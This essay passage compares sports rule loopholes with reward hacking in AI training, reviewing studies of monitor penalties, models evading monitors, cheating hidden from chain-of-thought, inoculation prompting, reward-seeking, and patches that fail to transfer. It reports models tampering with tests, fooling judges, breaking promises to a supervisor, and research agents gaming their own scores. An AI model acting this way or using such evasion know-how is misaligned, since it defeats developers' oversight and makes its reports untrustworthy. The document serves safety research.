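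These calculations assume that the monitor's mistakes are random. Real monitors make systematic mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit during training. When Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors, those with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had scored the same or higher before training. Most runs with an ordinary penalty from a real monitor still ended in cheating. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the language model acting as judge fell by 43 per cent. On the same model's answers, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. A developer who checks a monitor against a similar one could therefore miss the problem.

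A stronger penalty helped only up to a point. Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating, while heavier ones suppressed it more often but increased the pressure on the model to evade the monitor. The harshest version had double weight and grew as the monitor rated cheating more likely, and 40 per cent of runs under it collapsed into producing only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues also tried discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them, so that the model would learn less about what triggered the monitor. With the probe, this prevented one kind of evasion, but the model still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Discarding attempts did not help with the language-model judges. Using a more capable judge did help, and after training under the best one, the model solved 19.4 per cent of problems honestly, compared with 12.7 per cent under the standard judge.

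They then combined a better judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems in two other settings. In a medical chat, the model had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, and the improved judge cut this by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty incentive. In a biography-writing task, the model had learned to pad its answers with invented facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86 points, compared with nine for a probe and none for the ordinary judge.

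These are good results for a penalty that relies on judgment, but the researchers knew exactly what cheating to look for, and they tested only one small model, which wrote no reasoning before its answers. They conclude that better monitoring can't replace careful design of the environment, and that no method stopped all the cheating without some loss of performance.

Baum (2026) is more pessimistic in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. If breaking a rule still earns more reward than keeping it, after the expected penalty, training can lead a model to treat the rule as an obstacle, and further training can make it better at avoiding the monitor. Baum thinks better monitors help but lead to a contest in which even one loss may be unacceptable for developers. Baum analyzes incentives, mainly for safety rules, so the paper doesn't show how quickly a particular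 monitor would fail. Wong and colleagues' experiments are broadly consistent with this argument, but also show that the monitor's design makes a large difference.

### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

A model sometimes states in its chain of thought that it is going to cheat, so developers may want to monitor its reasoning. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of work by Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, penalising what a monitor finds there can make the reasoning less honest about the cheating without stopping it. The cheating is then harder for the developer to detect.

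Google later did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

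Suppose there were 100 cases of cheating at first and the number rose by 26 per cent, in line with the suspicious features. Cases the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it openly mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging the patch by the words the model used would have thought it a success. Judo referees face a similar difficulty when a penalty for not attacking leads competitors to make false attacks.

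This was a small run that Google didn't use for any product, and both the vocabulary and the features of the solutions are proxies for cheating. But mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable Google run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

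Penalizing only a model's final outputs may not fully protect its reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues (2026) showing that such penalties can also make reasoning less open. Developers who want to read the chain of thought for signs of cheating therefore have to check that it stays informative, even if they never train on it directly.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

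Cheating on tests matters more if it leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 again found that cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

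Wong and colleagues point out that the 2025 experiment primed its models to cheat, which may affect how well the result carries over to ordinary training. The UK AI Security Institute has since reproduced part of the result outside a company's production systems (Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

One explanation is that a model learns from its early training on text to associate cheating with other misconduct. If RL then rewards cheating, it may strengthen the other misconduct too. Inoculation prompting is meant to break the association. During training, the developer adds a line to the prompt that allows or even requests the shortcut. The model still takes it and earns the reward, but it is now following an instruction. The developer removes the line before people use the model, hoping the cheating will stop as well.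 *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) traces the method to two 2025 papers, one by Wichers and colleagues and one by Tan and colleagues.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles that they could pass by altering the checking program. When the researchers added a line saying that this would make the test pass perfectly, both models cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time in training. Cheating almost disappeared when they removed the line.

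Inoculation leaves the reward as easy to exploit as before, so a model that cheats on nearly every puzzle in training gets little practice at solving them. It may prevent the cheating from spreading, but developers would still have to repair the environment if they wanted the model to learn the task. A user's request could also trigger the cheating if it happened to resemble the prompt line used in training.

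Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* notes that even with inoculation prompting, the models in Anthropic's 2025 study became somewhat misaligned and still cheated afterwards. It adds that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic probably trained this way, cheats on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones. Redwood suggests this happens because, when every training prompt permits cheating, a model can earn just as much reward by cheating regardless of permission, so training gives it no reason to stop when the permission is removed.

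### A harmless reason to want a high score

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, proposed in 2026 that developers could try to choose in advance a fairly safe motive for a model to learn from faulty rewards. Redwood assumes that some rewards will always be faulty and that training on them will produce some unwanted motive. It compares this approach to a dam's spillway, which releases excess water in a controlled way so that it doesn't damage the dam.

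The proposed motive is a wish only to score well on the current task. Developers would describe this motive to the model before RL begins, through its written guidelines, documents created for the purpose, or example conversations. When RL later rewards cheating, it should strengthen the wish for a high score rather than something more dangerous, such as a wish for power.

Before people use the model, developers would satisfy its wish for a high score by telling it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. If the model couldn't get a program to pass its tests during training, it might make the tests stop early to get the points. In use, it would already have the points, so it could keep trying to fix the program and admit failure if it couldn't. This is purely a payoff change, since every permitted action now earns the same score.

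The plan requires the model to believe what developers say about its score, and to have decent motives left once the score no longer matters. Redwood is unsure about the second condition, because a wish for a high score is enough by itself to earn full reward in training and might crowd out everything else. It lists several other drawbacks:

- The model may cheat sooner and more often in training, because developers have described cheating for points as acceptable.
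- It may lose its persistence when the score is guaranteed, like a soccer team that has already qualified.
- Some cheating may be a habit that doesn't depend on wanting a score, and a guaranteed score wouldn't stop it.
- A model with one unified goal may be better at scheming than one with a collection of habits.

Redwood says tests are under way, but its article contains no experimental results. In a discouraging related experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training a model on specially written documents did not prevent cheating from leading to wider misconduct. Redwood suggests such documents as one way to instill the new motive. But the experiment didn't test that motive, and Redwood's other methods might work better.

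### Whether a patch carries over to other exploits

If exploits share a cause, a patch for one might remove others. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, provided early evidence that exploits are connected. According to Wong and colleagues, models that learned simple exploits in that study went on to more complex ones, including tampering. This is a reason to stop simple cheating early, but it doesn't show that training away one exploit will remove all the others a model has already learned.

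Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. If that is right, a developer could fix the loopholes in one environment after another and still end up with a model that looks for new ones.

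A larger test of patches came in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, in small models. For each kind, the agents worked against three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method's score was

(new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result),

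and its overall score was the geometric mean. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. This prevented the agents from succeeding with a patch for a single exploit.

For reward hacking, the benchmarks tested whether a model would act to earn a described reward and whether it would tamper with a grading checklist. Chen and colleagues then tried the leading method on a benchmark the agents had never seen, a set of text adventures in which earning points conflicts with behaving ethically. The method did better there than the untrained model, as the leading methods did for all ten kinds of misbehaviour.

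The result is encouraging, but none of these benchmarks involves passing tests on code. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unseen benchmarks that measured the same behaviour as the others, so the experiment doesn't show that a patch would carry over to a different kind of cheating. They also didn't check whether the improvement lasted through long RL on other tasks, which is where cheating usually develops. The patch they selected for reward hacking lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems by ten percentage points. Their check for lost ability missed this drop because it used too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

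Patches aimed at a single benchmark transferred poorly to others. Chen and colleagues tested this on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the benchmark the agents had worked on, but only 2.0 per cent on a second and −11.9 per cent on a third, where it made the model worse. A similar experiment used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. Performance on unseen benchmarks hardly changed on average, and some methods scored well on the target benchmark by making the model refuse almost everything. One left the model answering only about 6 per cent of harmless requests. Neither experiment concerned reward hacking, but a developer who patches one coding exploit and then tests only for that exploit could easily miss similar failures.

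The agents that invented the patches also cheated. Chen and colleagues caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score through random variation.

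## How well the sports cases predict the AI cases

In the table, "next exploit" means how soon after a patch somebody found another way to get much the same benefit.

| Case | Exploit | How people noticed | Main patch | Next exploit | Side effect | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Holding the ball | A 19–18 game, booing crowds | Hard limit | First season | Weaker teams lose a tactic | Limit holds, late fouling continues |
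| Soccer delays | Slow goalkeepers and restarts | Watching and timing matches | Back-pass ban, then hard limits | Weeks | Hurt players may avoid treatment | Less delay after a few months |
| Baseball | Waiting between pitches | Longer games | Hard limit | Before the first season | More stolen bases | Limit holds, games slowly lengthening |
| Judo and wrestling | Avoiding attack | Referees' judgment | Judged penalty | No clear date | More disqualifications | Judo rules fixed until 2028 |
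| American and Australian football | Fouls or conceded points that use up time | Televised games, coaches' remarks | Restored time, judged free kick | One season in Australia | NFL defences must choose between time and yards | Rules cover some fouls but not others |
| Points systems | Playing for a tie | League tables, statistics | Payoff change | First season in Spain | More fouling by leading teams | Hockey and soccer keep the new points |
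| Simulated agents | Circling or pausing | Watching the agents | Payoff change | No dates reported | Ending a run badly may pay | Safe shaping exists, wrong base rewards remain |
| Overlong answers | Padding | Comparing length with reward | Corrected rewards, hard limits | Developers found one in advance | Lower accuracy | Averaging flaw fixed, trade-off remains |
| Coding tests | Tampering with tests | Reading code, hidden tests | Closed loopholes, judged penalties | Same training run | Less open reasoning | Rare in some new models' test results |

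Every patch in these cases left an exploit open or created a new one. This is less informative than it looks, because people write at length about patches that go wrong and hardly mention the ones that work.

### Six patterns

Six patterns recur in the sports cases. The scores are judgments about how well the AI evidence fits each one.

| Pattern in sport | Score in the AI cases |
|---|---|
| Hard limits on observable conduct hold | Supported, if the system can't alter the measurement |
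| Behaviour drifts towards the limit | Contradicted, but by only one case |
| Exploits move to the nearest uncovered conduct | Movement supported, "nearest" untested |
| Judged penalties breed imitation of the approved conduct | Supported |
| Payoff changes create incentives elsewhere | Supported, with a proven exception |
| Penalties too severe to apply go unused | Contradicted |

The shot clock and the pitch clock worked because everyone could see when time ran out. A token limit on a language model is even harder to get around, since the software stops the answer at the limit. But basketball players can't tamper with the shot clock, whereas o3 disabled part of the timer that was measuring its code. A hard limit on an AI system therefore works only if the system can't tamper with the measurement.

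Whether players or models drift towards a limit probably depends on whether using the full allowance is an advantage. When a length penalty began at 8,000 tokens, average reasoning fell to about 4,000 instead of settling near the threshold. Pitchers benefit from waiting, but a model gains from extra tokens only if they make its answer more likely to be right. A model whose answers vary in length also has a reason to stay well below the threshold, because its longer answers could otherwise cross it. Some athletes also stayed well within their limit, as college basketball teams with a 45-second clock usually shot long before it ran out.

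Exploits also move in AI training. Wong and colleagues' model cheated in ways their probe missed, and Google's accidental penalty hid cheating without reducing it. Nobody has measured whether exploits move to the *nearest* behavior the patch doesn't cover, and there is a reason to doubt it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a study of how traits spread during RL, points out that a trait can't become more common if none of the model's attempts display it. A model will therefore tend to move to an exploit it already produces occasionally, however different that is from the old one. A soccer defender, by contrast, can think of kneeling to head the ball without ever having done it.

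When penalties depended on a referee's judgment, judoka learned to fake attacks and Australian footballers learned to look as if they were under pressure. Language models trained against a monitor likewise learned to write cheating answers that passed it. Such faking isn't inevitable, since better judges greatly reduced it in two of Wong and colleagues' settings.

Payoff changes had side effects in both fields. The NHL's overtime point led teams to play for overtime, and a penalty for each step can make it worthwhile for an agent to jump into a pit. Kendall and Lenten also cite soccer's golden goal, which ended extra time as soon as one team scored. Teams became so wary of conceding that extra time had fewer goals and more matches went to penalty shootouts. But Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, and no points system in sport has a similar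 guarantee.

Soccer referees rarely gave the free kick for holding the ball too long because they thought it too harsh. Training software applies penalties however harsh they are, so excessive ones do damage when applied, as Wong and colleagues' harshest penalty did. Sprinting suggests that official discretion matters more than severity. Since 2010 a single false start has disqualified a sprinter, and officials enforced the rule even against Usain Bolt at the 2011 world championships. A developer might still hesitate to scrap an expensive model, much like a referee facing a harsh penalty, but none of the AI cases tests this.

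### Opponents who complain

Athletes have opponents who watch for exploits and complain about them. In the comments on *Optimized for Something other than Winning*, a forum post about cricket, one reader describes a yearly cycle in the NFL in which New England finds a clever use of the rules, everyone else calls it unfair, some teams copy it, and the league bans it between seasons. Another reader describes Formula 1 teams complaining about each other's cars, including one with a fan that sucked air out from underneath it and one with six wheels.

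An AI developer usually has to create this kind of scrutiny. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models given hidden behaviours. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, one measuring how concerning the findings were and the other giving a pass or fail. The auditors hacked both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they hadn't established. A soccer player who dives to win a free kick has a similar incentive.

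Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing planted in them, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms. These models made up half of the training in the best version. That auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for the quality of those by the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

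The auditor learned from the harmless models that sometimes there is nothing to find. A wrestling referee who has to name one wrestler as passive can't conclude that neither is.

### The spirit of the game

Cricket's laws mention a "spirit of cricket" without defining it precisely. *Optimized for Something other than Winning* argues that this vagueness makes the sport harder to game, because players can't look for the cleverest tactic that stays just within the definition. Its example is India's MS Dhoni, who withdrew an appeal against England's Ian Bell and let him continue batting, although Bell was out under the laws.

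One commenter attributes the advantage to the order of moves: officials who write an exact rule move first, so players can search for a way around it, while a judge decides after seeing what a player did. Others object that a clever player would learn to predict the judge, and that a vague standard gives players too little idea of what is expected.

The AI cases support the first objection, since repeated training gives a model many chances to learn what a judge will accept. Cricket's history also shows the limits of an unwritten standard. In 1981 New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie a match against Australia. Australia's captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground so that the batsman couldn't hit it far enough. The tournament's rules allowed this. Both countries' prime ministers criticised it, and cricket's international governing body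 then banned underarm bowling in limited-overs matches.

In sports, a shared sense of what the game is for can stop many exploits that the rules allow. But understanding the designer's purpose isn't enough to stop an AI system from using such exploits. METR found that o3 cheated even though it could tell that users wouldn't want it to.

### Somerset's expulsion

A governing body can also punish a team that hasn't broken a rule. In May 1979 Somerset played Worcestershire in the Benson & Hedges Cup, a limited-overs cricket competition. Only a heavy defeat could stop Somerset from reaching the quarter-finals. Kendall and Lenten report that Somerset's captain, Brian Rose, asked the Test and County Cricket Board beforehand whether his plan was legal.

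*Rose by any other name* (Gibson, 1979) describes what followed. Rain had prevented play on the first day. On the second, Rose won the toss, chose to bat, and ended Somerset's innings after one over, with one run scored. Worcestershire scored two runs in ten balls and won. The match lasted 18 minutes, including a ten-minute break between innings, and ended before some spectators had reached their seats.

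The competition's qualifying rules penalised a team more for trying and losing heavily than for hardly trying. The journalist John Arlott wrote that "Rose did not infringe the laws, he exploited them", according to Wisden's *Brian Rose*. Eight days after the match, the board's disciplinary committee voted 17–1 to expel Somerset. Somerset voted for its own expulsion, and Derbyshire voted against. Glamorgan took its place, and the competition later changed its playing conditions. Somerset would have qualified without exploiting the rules, because rain washed out Glamorgan's last match.

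The expulsion punished Somerset for something the board had apparently said was legal, and it doesn't seem to have deterred other captains from using loopholes. That November, England's Mike Brearley sent every fielder to the boundary when the West Indies needed three runs from the last ball. Different authorities ran that match, though, so he may not have expected the same treatment. *I do declare* (Williamson, 2009) describes captains around 1980 searching for loopholes with increasing cynicism, especially in one-day cricket, which had fewer traditions.

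Badminton officials disqualified eight women at the 2012 Olympics for trying to lose matches to get easier opponents later. They acted under a written rule that already required players to use their best efforts. Like soccer's ban on deliberate tricks, the rule covered exploits that nobody had described in advance.

A developer can discard an AI model for behaviour its reward encouraged, without having to justify the decision to the model's supporters. But discarding it won't improve the next model unless the developer also changes the training.

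### More trials and more attempts

Sports administrators can seldom test a rule properly before they adopt it, and Kendall and Lenten doubt that even a trial would reveal every strange case. They describe a proposal to hold soccer's penalty shootout before extra time, so that the team that lost it would have to attack. Lenten and colleagues estimated from existing matches that this would triple the odds of a goal in extra time. A competition would have to adopt the idea to find out whether the estimate is right.

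Reward designers can rerun training with and without a patch, so their experiments can give much better evidence than sport can. But more attempts also make rare exploits easier to find. Suppose an exploit turns up by chance once in 10,000 attempts. Soccer tested its eight-second rule in 419 matches, which at one attempt per match would give about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the exploit. A training run with 100,000 attempts would almost certainly produce it, and the reward would then make it more common. Athletes also find exploits by thinking about the rules, so this comparison understates what they can do. Even so, a season of sport tests a patch much less severely than a long training run does.

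### What training selects for

Athletes already want to win when they first read a rule, but an AI system may start with no comparable aim. In RL, a program or model called the grader scores the system's answers. This training can teach the system habits that happen to score well, or it can teach the system to work out what the grader rewards and then do that. Researchers call the second strategy reward-seeking.

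Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure it. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, including news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders preferred a certain style of programming and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The second copy read the reverse. They then calculated

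grader gap = use of the style when the grader prefers it − use of the style when the other party prefers it.

If the first copy used the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. Without the second party, a model might adopt a style just because the documents mentioned it so often, or because it treated the style as something users wanted too.

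Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints (versions saved during training) from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run, while the models' preferences between other parties changed much less.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

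| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents reduced broken promises for the early checkpoint, probably because they all discussed honesty. The difference between the two sets is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

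This result weakens one objection to comparing athletes with AI systems. Athletes can change their tactics after reading a new rule, whereas the agent that circled on its bicycle could learn only from its rewards. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour after reading about the grader, before the grader had rewarded it for doing so. Sport may therefore be a better guide to language models trained with a lot of RL than to simpler systems. A model might also learn from an account of another model's punishment, as a cricket captain could learn from Somerset's. But a reward-seeking model would have a reason to heed that account only where it expected to be graded.

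Learning to hack rewards also seems to increase reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues measured OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b before and after Redwood Research trained it to hack its rewards. Its average gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 points. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which fitted Redwood's impression that it had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

Reward-seeking may not always grow during RL. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this growth by comparing the open model Olmo 3 before and after RL, and found none. This was a single project for a training course, but its code and results are public. Olmo's RL may also have differed from o3's in ways that matter, such as its length or variety.

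The framework that van der Weij and colleagues published with Apollo Research in December 2026 could help explain such differences. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* models the spread of traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average level = covariance of the trait with fitness ÷ average fitness.

Fitness here would be how strongly training reinforces an attempt. Suppose a model starts 20 per cent of its attempts by considering what the grader will reward. If those attempts score better, and training therefore gives them 1.2 times the weight of the others, their share rises to 24 ÷ 104, or about 23 per cent, after one round. If the advantage stayed the same, their share would reach about 91 per cent after 20 rounds.

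*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on small language models. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality, but traits that correlated with quality still spread, and traits that correlated with poor quality became rarer. A patch can therefore remove the reward for one exploit while the rest of training still favours thinking about the grader.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough. Each time its initial frequency is cut tenfold, multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor can offset the reduction. That real training works this way is a hypothesis, but it fits Apollo's prediction that more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

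Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising a reward-seeking model's bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader rewards. The patch would appear to work in training but might fail where the model isn't graded. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly consistent with a general drive to score well.

Anthropic's models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated ones. The sports cases have no obvious equivalent, since a defender who learns to get around the back-pass ban presumably doesn't become less honest away from soccer. Sports history is therefore little help in predicting this risk, which may be the most serious side effect of a faulty reward.

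### Going back to an earlier version

An AI developer can return to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared, whereas a league can't make players forget a trick. Judging by the o3 results, an early checkpoint may also be less reward-seeking. But the developer loses any useful skills the model learned after that checkpoint, and has to repair the reward before resuming training, or the exploit will probably come back.

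Starting again helps less if the new model learns from the old one's answers. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model, the teacher. They found that removing examples with an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly badly.

Researchers examined three traits in a version of Google's Gemini: confusion about the date, a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressions of negative emotion. For each of the first two, using a different teacher's answers to certain small sets of prompts removed the trait, but leaving those prompts out did not. Negative emotion depended less on the teacher. None of these traits was reward hacking, so the finding may not apply to it. Still, a developer who wants a clean start should check where the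 training examples came from as well as which checkpoint to use.

### How reliable the record is

Kendall and Lenten set out to collect rules that had unexpected consequences, drawing partly on an earlier review of 21 sports and partly on their own knowledge. Their survey is a good source of possible exploits, but it can't show how often rule changes fail. The Australian Football League made 51 rule changes in the two decades after it formed a rules committee in 1994. Kendall and Lenten give only one example of a chain in which one change forced another, from the quick restart of 2006 to the rushed-behind rule of 2009. They suspect there were others, but they don't count how many of the 51 changes worked.

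The sports cases include some successes. Cricket's Duckworth/Lewis method, which sets a fair target when rain shortens a match, replaced much worse systems and has lasted since 1997 with some refinement.

It also describes a natural experiment. In 1973 baseball's American League let teams have a designated hitter bat in place of the pitcher, while the National League continued to make pitchers bat for decades. Batting averages rose above the National League's, as intended. But American League pitchers also hit more batters with the ball, perhaps because they never had to bat and risk being hit in return. The evidence is clearest from before 1997, when teams from the two leagues didn't meet in the regular season. Few of the anti-stalling reforms had a comparison group this good.

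A more systematic review found that research on rule changes is generally weak. Rennie, Chesson and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of rule changes in football-code team sports*, screened 1,587 papers and found 46 suitable studies, of which 20 covered soccer, 16 rugby union, six rugby league and four Australian football. They judged the evidence to be at high risk of bias. No study could assign a rule to matches at random, and most didn't control for other things that changed at the same time. The studies were also too varied to combine their results statistically.

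The review found both unintended effects, such as longer breaks in play, and rules that changed behaviour without achieving their purpose. In rugby, for example, a rule could lower tackle height, a proxy for safety, without reducing concussions.

Of the sports in the six cases, this review covers only soccer and Australian football, and its search ended in August 2023, before soccer introduced its countdowns. It is a warning about this kind of research rather than a direct check on the six patterns.

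The AI evidence is selective too. Researchers often build environments with a loophole to study cheating, and many use small models because they are cheaper to train. Companies decide which of their failures to publish, and Google's accidental penalty on reasoning is well known because it chose to describe it.

Another weakness of the scores is that the patterns were selected when the AI results were already known, so any match is a fit to known results, not a successful forecast. If somebody noticed 20 patterns in sport, and each had an even chance of matching the AI cases by luck, there would be about a 98 per cent chance that at least six matched. Anyone who could choose which six to present could easily make sport look like an excellent guide.

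The wording of the patterns can also be adjusted to fit the results. Drift towards the limit did not occur in one AI case, but the pattern would still hold if it applied only when the agent benefits from using up the allowance. That condition is plausible, but because it was added to explain this case, the case can't also count as evidence for it.

### A fair test

A fair test would fix the predictions before anyone saw the results. Researchers could collect descriptions of reward patches that developers were about to try, and ask two groups of people what would happen. Both groups would know the task, the reward and the patch, but only one would have read the sports cases. They would give probabilities for precise outcomes, such as these:

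- With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the average answer will be longer than 7,000 tokens at the end of training.
- At least one of five named behaviours that the patch doesn't cover will be more common than in training without the patch.
- A monitor will approve a larger share of bad answers at the end of training than at the start.
- Doubling a penalty will lower the share of correct answers.

Researchers could score the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25.

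Developers would train each system several times with the patch and several times without it, starting from the same checkpoint, and publish every result. They should also measure a similar behaviour that the patch doesn't target, as Caley did with corner kicks in soccer. To catch slow drift, they would have to keep training long after the patch first seemed to work.

Nine cases are far too few for such a test. Suppose people who had read about sport were right 70 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. If each group judged different patches, the researchers would need roughly 90 patches per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would need fewer if both groups judged the same patches and tended to find the same ones difficult.

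The sports cases should also come from a fairer sample. Researchers could draw rule changes at random from old rulebooks and record what happened after each, including successful changes that nobody has written about since. The 51 Australian football changes would be a convenient place to start.

A third group of forecasters should get a short lesson in working out which actions a reward makes worthwhile, but no sports history. Simple arithmetic explains why hockey teams play for overtime and why an agent might jump into a pit. If this group forecast as well as the group that had read about sport, reward designers could skip the history and do the arithmetic.
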